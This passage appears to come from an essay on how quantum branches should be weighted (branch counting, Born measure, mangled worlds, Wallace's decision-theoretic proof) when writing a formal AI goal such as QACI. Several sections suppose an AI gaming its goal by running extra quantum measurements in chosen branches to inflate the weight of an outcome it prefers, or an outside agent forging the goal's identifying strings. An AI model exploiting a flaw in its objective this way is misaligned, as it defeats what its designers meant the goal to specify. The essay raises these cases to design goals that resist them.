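The argument depends on adding up the scores with equal weight. If the down branch has a Born measure of 1/2 and the other nine share the rest, weighting the scores by measure makes x = 1/2 the best choice. Khawaja recognizes this and argues for equal weights on the grounds that a person in a branch of small amplitude has the same nervous system and feels the same pain as anyone else. Weighting people by amplitude might require us to accept unbearable pain for millions in small branches in return for a modest benefit to a few in large ones. In Khawaja's view, amplitudes in quantum mechanics only determine what exists and how the state changes over time, and neither role has anything to do with how much a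 person matters.

Khawaja also argues from exchangeability, the principle that credences should not depend on the order in which events occur if their frequencies are the same. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten people to the ten branches, and the same number of people see "down" in each. You are in the down branch in 9! = 362,880 of them, so if you consider them all equally likely, your credence that you are in that branch should be one in ten. But the branches also differ in amplitude, so swapping two people may move one of them from a heavy branch to a light one. Anyone who thinks that amplitude matters has a reason to deny that the assignments are equally likely.

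These are serious arguments about what to believe and whom to care about, and the one about pain is hard to answer. They are less useful for writing a goal that must identify a file. The people writing the goal are not trying to be fair to the branches in which a blank disk turned into a copy of that file. They also have no obvious observer whose eyes open at a particular time. If they choose the AI as the observer, it can increase the weight of "no" by having someone run measurements in the "no" branches before it looks at the message. Khawaja's second case works the same way, since keeping your eyes closed raises the weight of "up" from 1/2 to 2/3.

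Khawaja replies to the concern about vagueness by pointing to other probabilities that may be vague. The chances in statistical mechanics depend on a law that the early universe had very low entropy, and nobody has said exactly how low. Physicists still use those chances to guide their beliefs. If acceptable definitions of "branch" give an outcome a range of different shares of the branches, a person could hold an imprecise credence that covers the whole range. Alternatively, each definition might require a precise credence, and a claim about what one ought to believe would be true only if it held under every definition.

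That may be good enough for a person, but a formal goal has to rank actions. If the weight of "yes" lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the formula does not settle whether "yes" beats "no". A range entirely above 1/2 would settle this, but refinement can change branch ratios a great deal, and the goal would still have to specify which definitions are acceptable. Indexed Branch-Counting avoids the inconsistency over time and ignores splitting after the observation. It fails the other tests for much the same reasons as plain counting.

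### Branches of equal amplitude

*Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, by Saunders, proposes a way of counting branches that agrees with the Born rule. It is modeled on Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the states of a gas. The positions and speeds of the molecules vary continuously, so there are infinitely many exact states. Boltzmann divided the range of possibilities into small cells of equal size and counted those. Changing the cell size changes the number of cells but barely affects the ratio between two counts.

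Saunders does the same with histories. He chooses a small amplitude τ (tau) as the unit, divides the decohering histories into pieces that each have an amplitude of size τ, and counts the pieces in which each outcome happens. In the earlier experiment, outcomes A and B had amplitudes of 0.577 and 0.816. If τ is 0.0577, then τ² is 1/300, so A contains 100 pieces and B contains 200. If τ is ten times smaller, A contains 10,000 pieces and B contains 20,000.

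The squares come from geometry. Histories that have decohered are at right angles to each other in the space of quantum states, so their sizes combine by Pythagoras' theorem. Two perpendicular pieces of length τ have a combined length of √2 · τ, and N of them have a length of √N · τ. The number of pieces in an outcome is therefore its squared amplitude divided by τ². In the ratio between two outcomes, τ cancels:

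N(A) / N(B) = (squared amplitude of A) / (squared amplitude of B)

An outcome seldom contains a whole number of pieces, so Saunders, in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, expresses probabilities as intervals. Suppose "up" has a Born measure of 0.735 and we divide the state into ten equal pieces. At best, seven lie wholly within "up", two lie wholly outside it, and one straddles the boundary. The probability of "up" is then between 0.7 and 0.8. With 100 pieces, it is between 0.73 and 0.74. Different divisions never contradict each other, because every interval contains the Born measure.

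Saunders compares this with counting cells of equal volume, whatever their amplitude, and leaving out only those with zero amplitude. If there are three such cells and each has some amplitude, each has a probability of 1/3. But if we redraw the border between the second and third so that one contains all of their combined amplitude, the empty one is no longer counted and the first cell's probability rises to 1/2, though the state is the same. Our fourth test is meant to catch this kind of dependence on description. Counting cells of equal amplitude avoids it, because a cell with a third of the total squared amplitude is one of three equal pieces however we divide the rest.

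The new count also does well on the other tests. Suppose the "no" branch contains a million pieces and a laboratory there makes ten two-way measurements with even odds. Each of the 1,024 results contains about 977 pieces and the total is still a million, so a person cannot create more pieces by splitting the branch. A chance copy with a Born measure of 10⁻³⁰¹ gets at most that share. If the unit is larger than this, the copy does not fill even one piece, and its weight lies between zero and one unit's share. But the rule only compares branches. If a single branch contains the laptop's file and a million copies on other disks, counting branches doesn't determine how to divide the weight among them.

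Khawaja argues that this is not really a count of branches. Decoherence was supposed to define what a branch is. The definition can tolerate more or less interference between branches, but no threshold yields pieces of equal amplitude. At each threshold, the ratio of the branch numbers depends on how the apparatus responds, not on the particle's amplitudes. So Saunders must either add a new link between amplitude and branch number to the theory or give up the definition that made branches respectable. Khawaja also denies that the jumps in ordinary counting matter, because many legitimate questions about a quantum state have answers that jump, such as whether it has an exactly definite energy.

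Saunders answers, in effect, that decoherence never supplied a number of branches, so the new count has nothing to contradict. Any count has to group decohered histories somehow, and grouping them leaves them decohered. Saunders also resists the charge that the rule merely assumes the Born rule, because amplitude is part of the structure of the state, unlike the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch. We think Khawaja is right that decoherence alone does not lead to equal amplitudes, and that Saunders is right that it doesn't lead to any other definite count. People who write a formal goal can leave the dispute open, because they can stipulate their units. Once they do, they might as well write the squared amplitudes into the formula and skip the counting.

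Two related proposals reach the same numbers. Stoica (2022), in *Born rule from counting states*, describes the quantum state as a collection of equally large basic states, packed more densely in some places than in others, and counts them. Some of these states may interfere with each other later, so they are not branches in the sense used here. McKenzie, in *Many Discrete Worlds*, assumes a fixed, finite number of worlds that never split, distributed in proportion to Born measure. With 40 worlds and three independent outcomes of probability 3/4, 1/2 and 3/5, all three happen in nine worlds. McKenzie assumes the Born rule rather than trying to derive it. A small enough number of worlds would help with goals, because if there were far fewer than 10³⁰¹, a typical chance copy of a 1,000-bit string would not exist anywhere.

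### Worlds too small to survive

Hanson (2001), in *When Worlds Collide*, tries to derive the Born rule from ordinary branch counting, without choosing units of equal amplitude. In his proposal, known as mangled worlds, the smallest branches do not last. Decoherence is never perfect, so a little interference always remains between a large branch and a small one. This interference has a negligible effect on the large branch but may overwhelm the small one.

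Hanson compares the sizes of the terms that drive each branch. Let δ be the amplitude of the small branch divided by that of the large one, and let ε measure how much coherence remains between them. If the large branch's own term has size 1, the small branch's own term has size δ² and the term that connects them has size εδ. If ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 10⁻¹², the small branch's own term is 10⁻²⁴ and the connecting term is 10⁻²², a hundred times larger, so what happens in the small branch depends mostly on the large one. Hanson conjectures that this either destroys the observers in the small branch or turns them into observers who remember the large branch's history.

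Counting only the surviving branches can give the right frequencies. In the earlier example, a laboratory made 100 measurements with a probability of 0.9 for "up", and the sequences with 90 or more ups account for slightly over half of the total Born measure. If every branch smaller than one with 90 ups gets mangled, about 1.9 × 10¹³ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ branches survive, and nearly nine in ten of those have exactly 90 ups. Most surviving observers therefore remember the frequency that the Born rule predicts, although the vast majority of the original branches had about 50 ups.

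We put the cutoff at the right place by hand. Hanson argues that it should lie near there, at the median of the measure, because measure is what does the mangling. Hanson (2003), in *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics*, works out a model in which branches shrink at random until they reach the cutoff. If an outcome produces G new branches, each F times the size of its parent, the number of survivors is proportional to

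F · G · erfc(−ln F / √(2s))

Here F · G is the Born measure of the outcome, and s describes how widely background events had already spread the sizes of the branches. The function erfc equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as its argument grows. When s is 10¹⁰, the correction reaches 1/3 only for branches more than 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than their parents, so the model follows the Born rule very closely.

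The formula also shows why splitting a branch no longer raises its weight. Ten even measurements in the "no" branch make G = 1,024 and F = 1/1,024, so F · G is still 1. We calculate that the correction lowers the weight of "no" by about 0.006%, because the resulting branches are smaller and more of them fall below the cutoff. A chance copy likewise gets almost exactly its Born measure. An attacker might do better by limiting decoherence in a branch, because the theory seems to predict that states in which decoherence is rarer will predominate. Hanson regards that prediction as potentially problematic. The vague number of branches is also still a problem, since a finer description makes every branch smaller and the cutoff would have to move accordingly.

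All this depends on the cutoff being sharp and in the right place. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) calls the assumption of a uniform cutoff highly dubious. It also argues that the direct coupling between two visibly different worlds must be very small, whereas Hanson takes it to be similar in strength to the forces within each world. With such weak coupling, a branch would have to be much smaller than Hanson assumes before a large one could dominate it. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) gets a cutoff by changing the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, so that branches of relatively low amplitude disappear. That makes the mechanism definite but loses the appeal of Hanson's proposal, that it needs no new physics.

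Strasberg and Schindler (2023), in *Shearing Off the Tree*, looked for a similar effect in the unmodified equation. They simulated a quantum system with up to 25,000 dimensions and a property that could be 0 or 1, and considered histories that specify this property at many successive times. The times were far enough apart for the system to settle in between, so each resembled a fresh trial. With 250 times there are 2²⁵⁰ histories, too many to examine one by one, so they grouped the histories by the number of ones and measured how strongly each group interfered with the others.

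For histories of 25 steps with even odds, the larger system showed good decoherence and no clear pattern. At 250 steps, groups whose number of ones was close to the Born prediction were still decoherent, but interference began to grow about one standard deviation from the prediction and came close to its maximum further out. The same pattern appeared when the odds were 80 to 20. The histories that stayed separate had about 80% ones, even though most possible histories have about half. If this held generally, plain counting would go wrong partly because most of the histories it counts are not branches.

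Strasberg and Schindler doubt that the result explains the Born rule in general, but say they do not know. When they made the two parts of the system interact very strongly, the pattern no longer matched anything recognisable. They suspect that a long and unusual history confines the system to a small fraction of its possible states, too few to hide the interference.

If so, this effect probably doesn't eliminate chance copies. A system with 25,000 dimensions has room for at most 25,000 fully separate branches, so it is bound to run out of room. A laptop and its surroundings contain at least 10²⁴ particles. Even if each had only two states, there would be 2 to the power of 10²⁴ dimensions, which is ample room for the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ configurations of a short file. The simulations therefore give no reason to expect that interference will eliminate chance copies of the goal's string, and the weighting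 rule still has to make them negligible.

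## Born measure as the weight written into the goal

If the formula uses squared amplitudes, each occurrence of the pattern counts in proportion to its Born measure. The formula could instead use the amplitude itself or its fourth power, but only the square keeps the total weight the same when a branch splits.

### Why the square

Hugh Everett, who proposed quantum mechanics without collapse in 1957, argued that two requirements make a branch's weight proportional to the square of the size of its amplitude. The weight must depend only on that size, and when a branch divides, its weight must equal the sum of the new branches' weights.

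By Pythagoras' theorem, as before, a branch of size r that divides into parts of sizes r₁ and r₂ has r² = r₁² + r₂². Since the weights must add up,

g(√(r₁² + r₂²)) = g(r₁) + g(r₂)

Now write f(x) for the weight of a branch whose squared amplitude is x. The equation becomes

f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v)

Since f(1/2) + f(1/2) = f(1), f(1/2) is half of f(1). By the same reasoning, f(x) = c · x for every fraction x, where c = f(1). Weights are never negative, so f never falls as x grows. Its value at any irrational x therefore lies between its values at nearby fractions on either side, so f(x) = c · x there too. Hence g(r) = c · r². If the total weight is 1, then c = 1 and the weight is the Born measure.

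Powers of the amplitude other than the square fail as weights when a laboratory in one branch runs ten two-way measurements with even odds. Each of the 1,024 new branches has 1/32 of the original amplitude.

| Weight of a branch | Effect of the ten measurements on the total |
|---|---|
| The same for every branch | 1,024 times larger |
| Amplitude | 32 times larger |
| Squared amplitude | No change |
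| Fourth power of amplitude | 1,024 times smaller |

Under the first two rules, an AI that wanted "no" to win would run random number generators in the "no" branches, and under the last it would run them in the "yes" branches. With squared amplitudes it gains nothing either way, so the Born measure passes the test about later splittings and also resists deliberate splitting. It passes the test about vague branch numbers as well, because describing 100 branches as 10,000 is another way of dividing them. Quantum evolution preserves the total weight, so the goal doesn't have to specify a special moment at which to weigh the branches.

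A little interference remains between branches, so the sums are not quite exact. In *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics*, Hsu (2015) puts the typical overlap between two recorded outcomes at about e⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of independent ways the apparatus can vary. N is enormous for any everyday object, so the error is far too small to affect a comparison between "yes" and "no".

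Lela (2026), in *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, proves a related theorem from a different starting point. Lela considers records, which are stable, readable traces such as a pointer position, and the set of possible futures in which each record holds. Dividing a record into finer ones sorts its futures into groups that do not overlap. If weights add over such groups, they also add over the finer records.

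The theorem needs two further conditions. Records that divide in the same ways must have the same weight, where Lela describes each division by the amplitude sizes of its two parts. The possible divisions must also include every pair of sizes that Pythagoras' theorem allows. Together these conditions imply that weight depends only on amplitude, which Everett assumed. The rest of the proof is the same as above. We think this is a modest gain, because describing divisions by amplitude sizes already prevents anything else about a record from affecting its weight.

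The need for rich divisions is more interesting. Lela gives an example of a rule that works for every even split but is not the Born measure:

g(r) = r² · (1 + ε sin(4π log₂ r))

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1. An even split divides r by √2, which takes the sine through one full cycle, so the two halves add up to the original weight. An uneven split can change the total. With ε = 0.5, we calculate that a branch of weight 1 that divides into parts with squared amplitudes of 0.84 and 0.16 has a total weight of only about 0.64 afterwards. Tests with fair quantum coins would not reveal this, but an AI could still shift weight by using biased ones.

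Lela leaves open whether real records divide richly enough. A pointer reading is a plausible candidate, because a vast number of microscopic arrangements give the same reading and can be grouped in many ways. Even four finer records, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, can be grouped to give a division at every tenth. If the weight varies continuously with amplitude, the divisions only need to come arbitrarily close to every ratio. The answer only affects whether the Born measure has alternatives. A designer can use the Born measure either way, because it adds up correctly under any split.

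### An argument from rational choice

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational person who believes in many worlds has to weight outcomes by Born measure. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed this into a theorem about an agent who knows the quantum state and is choosing between bets on a measurement. Every result will occur, so a bet determines what reward each of the agent's future selves gets.

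Wallace assumes that the agent can get any reward, make measurements with any set of weights, erase the record of a result while keeping the reward, and choose small variations on any available act. He then puts six conditions on the agent's preferences.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | Anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c |
| Diachronic consistency | If all the future selves would prefer one way of continuing, so does the present self |
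| Microstate indifference | Microscopic differences within the same large-scale situation do not matter |
| Branching indifference | A measurement that changes nobody's reward is neither good nor bad |
| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the physical states that the acts produce |
| Continuity | Tiny changes to two acts do not reverse a preference between them |

Take a particle in an equal superposition of + and −. Bet A pays a prize on +, and bet B pays the same prize on −:

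A: 0.707 |+; prize⟩ + 0.707 |−; no prize⟩

B: 0.707 |−; prize⟩ + 0.707 |+; no prize⟩

Now suppose the future selves erase the result and keep only the prize or the lack of one. Both bets then end in the same state:

0.707 |erased; prize⟩ + 0.707 |erased; no prize⟩

State supervenience makes the agent indifferent between the two bets with erasure. Branching indifference means the future selves don't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency the present self doesn't either. The agent must therefore be indifferent between A and B, which means giving + and − equal weight. If the amplitudes were unequal, the two final states would differ and the argument would fail.

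Wallace handles unequal amplitudes by dividing the larger branch. Suppose a bet pays on a result with Born measure 2/3. The future self who wins can then make a two-way measurement with even odds, which changes nobody's reward. This leaves three branches of equal amplitude, two with the prize, so the agent must value the bet as much as one that pays on two out of three equally weighted results. From cases like these, Wallace shows that the agent must maximize the average value of the rewards, weighted by Born measure.

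Branch counting violates these conditions because it is sensitive to extra measurements. A rule that the philosopher David Albert invented as a counterexample also violates them. It multiplies each branch's Born measure by the agent's body mass, on the grounds that there is more of a fat agent to care about. An agent who followed it would want the versions of themselves that win to overeat and those that lose to diet, and might hire people to enforce this. A formal goal would have a similar defect if it multiplied Born measure by the brightness of the laptop's screen, because the AI would have a reason to turn up the screens in whichever branches suited it.

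*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects, in a passage added after Wallace's proof appeared, that he shows only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and that the real question is whether to accept those assumptions. Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, finds some formal problems in the proof and suggests corrections. In a second part with the same title, Mandolesi (2018) criticizes ambiguities in the concepts behind the proof and denies that it shows how a rational believer in many worlds should make decisions.

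### Caring about branches, and simply choosing the weights

If every result is certain to occur, it is unclear what the agent's "probabilities" measure. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that they measure how much the agent cares about each future branch. Someone about to measure a particle's spin knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down", so has nothing to be uncertain about. But the person still has to weigh the successors' interests against each other, and can use the Born measure to do so.

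This reading weakens the case for one premise of Deutsch's original proof, that how one measures a quantity makes no difference as long as the rewards are the same. The premise seems harmless to someone who is merely unsure of the result, but it is less obvious to someone who cares about every successor, since different methods might produce different sets of successors. Greaves therefore thinks that believers in many worlds should accept the Born rule more or less as a starting point. The theorem then shows that accepting the rule is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who refuses to.

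Someone who writes a formal goal can stipulate how much each branch counts without proving that all rational agents would agree, because a goal states what to pursue. Wallace's conditions are still useful to them as specifications. They want an AI that ignores irrelevant branching, whether or not rationality requires it. They also want diachronic consistency, because an AI without it could have a reason to sabotage its own later decisions.

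The people writing the goal can also express concern for people in small branches without giving up the Born measure. The philosopher Huw Price suggested that an agent might treat its future selves as a just ruler treats subjects, and refuse to let one suffer for the others' benefit. Wallace replies that the agent can get most of this by giving bad outcomes much lower scores. The exception is an outcome treated as unacceptable at any weight, however small, because treating an outcome that way violates continuity. In a goal, such an outcome would outweigh everything else, because nearly everything physically possible happens in some branch.

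### Can many-worlds have a Born rule?

Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that nobody can justify the Born rule in a many-worlds theory, whether as an axiom, by deduction or by induction.

A Born axiom would have to apply to things like branches, instruments or observers, but the basic laws of many-worlds describe only a quantum state and the equation it obeys. The rest emerges through decoherence. Adlam and Barandes compare adding a Born axiom to working out from chemistry that tables exist, then declaring by axiom that they are yellow. One could make branches fundamental, but the theory would then lose much of its advantage over rivals that add structure to single out one actual world.

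In their view, deduction fails because a conclusion about probability needs a premise about probability. The premise could be that people ought to set their credences by squared amplitude, but this gives a sceptic no reason to comply, and another scientist could propose a conflicting premise. Symmetries don't help either. A dartboard's symmetry lets you predict where a dart will land only if you know something about how people throw, and many-worlds has no equivalent of the throw, because all the branches exist and nothing selects one.

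They raise a similar objection to Wallace's conditions, asking why anyone should be rational in that sense. To answer that rational people are more likely to succeed already assumes a probability, and in some branches people break every rule and prosper anyway. Even a bookmaker's threat of certain loss fails, because in some branches the bookmaker unaccountably does not carry out the bets.

Induction requires the future to resemble the past. In many-worlds, however, a long run of results that fit the Born rule is followed by every possible continuation. Some continuations fit the rule and others don't, so past success gives no reason to expect one kind over the other unless we already have a way of weighting them.

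A month later, Wallace defended the opposite position in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, without mentioning their paper. On his view, if quantum mechanics is right, objective probabilities are squared amplitudes of decohered branches, or at least depend on nothing else. He points out that philosophers disagree about what objective probability is in any theory. Some identify it with frequencies, and others take it as a basic feature of the world. He also thinks critics reason backwards when they reject a successful physical theory because it conflicts with their philosophy. Few people would reject relativity because it clashed with their view of the passage of time.

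Wallace is right that single-world theories also leave the link between chance and belief unexplained. As he noted in 2009, ordinary decision theory postulates it. But this does not fully answer Adlam and Barandes. In a single world with chances, one outcome happens instead of another, and the chance is the chance of that outcome happening. Many-worlds has to explain what replaces this selection, and the success of quantum physics doesn't by itself provide that explanation.

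Much of the dispute no longer matters once the goal stipulates the weights. A preference can refer to files and laptops even though they don't appear in fundamental physics. The formula still has to specify what it is weighting, but it can do this with a projection operator for a question such as "does this disk contain the string?", without listing branches. Finding the right operator is hard, as QACI shows, but it would be hard in a single world too. The sceptic's objection that there is no reason to comply also stops mattering, since an AI that already has the goal doesn't need persuading.

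The designers who choose the goal may still need a reason to weight branches by Born measure. Suppose the goal leads to a good result in branches with a total measure of 0.999 and to disaster in the rest. This will reassure the designers only if they take measure as a guide to what to expect or whom to care about. Stipulating the weights does not tell them whether they should, so the arguments of Wallace and Greaves still matter. Adlam and Barandes argue that all such arguments fail, and conclude that many-worlds is not a viable theory if so. In a single world that obeys the Born rule, the designers would face an ordinary 0.1% risk of disaster.

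### Maverick branches and contrary evidence

Everett called branches "maverick" if their results depart strongly from the Born rule. Even if a particle comes out "up" 99% of the time, there is a branch in which a laboratory records a thousand downs in a row. Hsu argues that proofs based on rational choice are circular because they assume that the reasoner is not in such a branch. The proofs rely on decoherence, and the claim that decohered branches will stay separate is itself a claim about probability. In some maverick histories decoherence fails, and nothing may resemble a classical world.

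Hsu thinks that if we impose the Born measure by hand to explain why we are not in a maverick branch, the measure would govern which branch a particular consciousness is assigned to, yet nothing in the quantum state corresponds to a consciousness that still has to be assigned. It would be as if an alien, who would have to exist outside the game, were playing a game on a quantum computer and experienced only one of the many branches inside it.

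A formal goal also imposes the measure by hand, but only to set how much each branch contributes to a total. It doesn't assign anyone to a branch or explain why we see normal statistics. The circularity is harmless here because small overlaps are unimportant by the goal's own definition. If all scores are between 0 and 1, a set of maverick branches with a total measure of 10⁻⁵⁰ can change the weighted average by at most 10⁻⁵⁰. The scores must be bounded, because a score of −10⁶⁰ in one of those branches would outweigh everything else.

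An AI in a maverick branch would still have a reason to act well there. The branch's tiny measure multiplies the scores of all the AI's local options equally, so their ranking stays the same. The AI may learn the wrong physics from its abnormal data, as a person would.

Dawid and Thébault (2014), in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, raise a different problem. They grant Wallace's conditions for the sake of argument, and ask what would happen if a radioactive isotope decayed in a pattern that contradicted the Born rule. The pattern would count against ordinary quantum mechanics but not against many-worlds, because many-worlds implies that some branch contains the pattern, and the conditions of rationality do not depend on data. The theorem would still recommend betting according to the Born rule, while any sensible physicist would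 bet on the pattern continuing.

Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold avoid this by letting people learn branch weights from experiments, much as they would learn chances. Dawid and Thébault accept that this makes the theory testable but complain that it explains nothing, since one could adjust the weights to fit any statistics.

A goal with a fixed rule can still respond to evidence. In a goal like QACI, the formula fixes only the squaring, and the amplitudes vary between candidate worlds. Suppose the observations that identify the right world include one of the earlier records of 100 measurements with exactly 90 ups. The record's Born measure is 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ in a world whose physics gives "up" a probability of 0.9, but only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, in a world where that probability is 0.5. All else being equal, a formula that sums squared amplitudes gives the first world about 10¹⁶ times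 as much weight.

The strange isotope would likewise shift the weight towards a more complicated world whose squared amplitudes match the decays. But a formula that depended only on whether the record occurs in some branch would not distinguish between these worlds.

### The same score in one world or many

A goal with Born weights tells the AI to maximize

Σ w(h) · S(h)

where h runs over the decohered histories, w(h) is the Born measure of a history and S(h) is the score of what happens in it. If collapse never occurs, all the histories exist and this is a weighted total.

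Now suppose that each measurement collapses the state, so that only one history happens. As in the formula for a history, let P₁ and P₂ stand for the first two results, and write ‖P₁ψ‖² for the squared length of the part of the initial state ψ that P₁ keeps. This is the probability of the first result. The collapse then rescales the surviving part to length 1, so the probability of the second result, given the first, is

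‖P₂P₁ψ‖² / ‖P₁ψ‖²

Multiplying the two probabilities cancels the denominator and leaves ‖P₂P₁ψ‖², which is the Born measure of the history. The same cancellation happens with later measurements. Each history therefore happens with probability w(h), and the expected score is the same sum as before.

For example, suppose outcomes A and B have Born measures of 1/3 and 2/3, and an action scores 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. The Born-weighted sum is 0.9 · 1/3 + 0.3 · 2/3 = 0.5, whether both outcomes happen or only one. Branch counting would give 0.6 if there were exactly two branches, but an expected score of 0.5 if collapse left only one. An AI with a counting goal would therefore have to work out which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. With Born weights, it can leave the question open, since any mixture of the two interpretations also gives 0.5.

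The agreement continues after the AI sees a result. In many-worlds the other branches still exist, but the AI can no longer affect them, so they add the same constant to the score of every option. Wallace likewise argues that a person who believes in many worlds and follows the Born rule chooses between bets in the same way as a person who believes in a single world and follows its chances.

This equivalence is exact only if the collapse theory gives the histories the same probabilities as the Born rule. Wallace notes that one can treat collapse after decoherence as a harmless shortcut in calculations, whereas theories in which collapse is a physical process predict different results in sufficiently delicate interference experiments. If such a theory were true, the AI would have to use that theory's probabilities, though for a file on a laptop the difference from the Born rule should be negligible.

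The goal also has to be a plain average in which each history's score doesn't depend on the others. QACI's rule of keeping only the heaviest world-state violates this condition, since it can favour an answer that the person would almost never store in a single world with collapse. A preference for variety violates it too. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others, which is impossible if there is only one world.

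## What Born measure does with copies made by chance or on purpose

Noise that could produce any 1,000-bit string produces the right one in only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its branches, by Born measure. This is not enough to make the copies harmless, because the laptop's own file may have an equally small measure. If the laptop took its string from a quantum random number generator, the right string also appears in only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the laptop's branches. The copies' effect depends on the ratio of their total measure to the measure of the target event. The derivation of that ratio below is our own.

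### The ratio of copies to target

Write m_E for the Born measure of the branches that contain the laptop, and m_A for the measure of the branches that contain some other agent, who makes k attempts at writing random n-bit strings. Each attempt hits the right string with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≈ k · 2⁻ⁿ

as long as k is far below 2ⁿ. The copies therefore have a total measure of about k · 2⁻ⁿ · m_A. If the laptop's string came from quantum randomness, the target has a measure of 2⁻ⁿ · m_E, and the two small factors cancel:

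copies / target ≈ k · m_A / m_E

Lengthening the string from 1,000 bits to a million reduces the weight of the copies and the target by the same factor, so their relative weight doesn't depend on the string's length.

Now suppose an earlier record fixed the string. The string might come from a table of random numbers printed years before, and the goal might already identify that table and restrict the search to branches that descend from it. All the laptop's branches then contain the right string, while the agent still has to guess it. The ratio becomes k · 2⁻ⁿ · m_A / m_E, and every extra bit halves it.

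Most real files lie somewhere between these extremes. Part of an encyclopedia depends on accidents, such as who won a close battle, but much of the rest follows from them, because the winner's name then turns up in a hundred articles. Suppose the real history produces exactly this text in 2⁻ᵃ of the laptop's branches, and the agent hits on it in 2⁻ᵇ of its attempts. Then

copies / target ≈ k · 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁻ᵃ⁾ · m_A / m_E

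The difference b − a is the number of bits that the real history explains and the copier has to guess. The results below are for 1,000 bits, 2¹⁰⁰ attempts and m_A = m_E, with archive numbers that we chose as an illustration.

| Origin of the 1,000 bits | a | b | Copies / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum random number generator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ |
| Record that the goal has already located | 0 | 1,000 | 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁷¹ |
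| Archive, and the agent guesses blindly | 200 | 1,000 | 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹¹ |
| Archive, and the agent has a good model of its history | 200 | 320 | 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶ |
| Archive, and the agent has a perfect model | 200 | 200 | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ |

An archive loses its protection as the copier's model improves. In the extreme case, an agent could simulate planets like Earth on a quantum computer and write down whatever encyclopedias those planets produce. Each attempt would then have the same chance of producing the right text as the real history does.

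The two measures m_A and m_E need not be equal. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* points out that every exact history is highly specific, while a broad class of histories can be common. "Some agent somewhere writes random strings" describes a broad class, while "this laptop, with this user" describes a narrow one. Accidents that the archive mentions do not change the comparison, since the copier has to guess them too. But an accident that the laptop depended on and that left no trace in the archive makes m_E smaller without making the copier's task harder. A thousand such accidents, each with even odds, would remove 1,000 bits of protection.

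Searching only the future of a located record removes this problem for the string. Accidents from before the record no longer count, because m_E and m_A then both refer to branches that contain the record. The problem remains for the record itself, so the record must be long and hard to model.

### Where a computer's random bits come from

The favourable rows of the table may not apply to an ordinary random file, even though few laptops contain a device sold as a quantum random number generator. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that all the randomness people use successfully, in coin tosses as much as in gases, begins as quantum uncertainty.

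Their main calculation models molecules as billiard balls. A tiny uncertainty in a ball's position grows at each collision by a factor of 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius and l is the distance it travels between collisions. For real billiard balls, with a radius of 2.9 centimetres and a metre between collisions, the factor is about 70. The smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, then reaches the size of a ball after eight collisions, compared with 25 for bumper cars. In air and water, quantum uncertainty is large enough to determine which molecule hits which within a single collision.

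This noise reaches coin tosses through the nervous system. Jostling molecules make the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a millisecond, which is enough to change a typical toss by half a turn. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that their model of the toss leaves out a great deal, and they offer it only as a plausibility argument.

A well-built computer can shield its calculations from such noise, and its "random" numbers are then fully determined by its starting state. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the noise enters when somebody sets up that starting state. Suppose a laptop stretches a 128-bit seed, taken from the timing of keystrokes, into 1,000 bits. In our formula, a is 128, and b is 1,000 for an agent that guesses blindly, so the ratio is 2⁻⁷⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻²³³. But if the agent runs the same stretching program on its own random seeds, b is 128 and the ratio returns to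 2¹⁰⁰. Whoever writes a goal should therefore rely only on the seed and assume that it is quantum-random.

The physicist Sean Carroll suggested the digits of π as a counterexample, because people can bet on the millionth digit and no quantum process affects it. Albrecht and Phillips answer that such a bet is fair only if nobody picks the digit with its value in mind, so the randomness comes from the choice of digit. A string from π would occur in every branch that contains the laptop, whatever the noise did. But a copier would only have to guess where in π the string starts.

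### Can aliens forge the question?

The ratio helps answer a question Leake left open, whether aliens could use many-worlds to forge QACI's strings. The answer is different for the archive that identifies our world, such as a dump of Wikipedia, than for the random question file in the archive's future.

An alien with no connection to Earth would have to forge the archive first. Suppose the archive has a billion bits, and only one in a thousand depends on Earth's history in a way the alien must guess. That still leaves a million bits of protection, which 2¹⁰⁰ attempts reduce by only 100. If the question is quantum-random, having to forge it too adds no protection, because it lowers the measure of the alien and the laptop by the same factor. All the protection therefore comes from the archive, and it holds unless the alien can model Earth's history almost perfectly or untraced accidents make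 m_E extremely small. We know of no way to calculate how small those accidents make it.

An alien in our own universe has an easier task. It only has to match the question, because the real archive already exists in its past or somewhere else in the same branches. Here m_A may be as large as m_E, because every branch with the laptop may also contain the alien. With a quantum-random question, the ratio is then k. Under many-worlds, such an alien can match the question, and making the file gigabytes long, as Leake proposes, does not prevent this.

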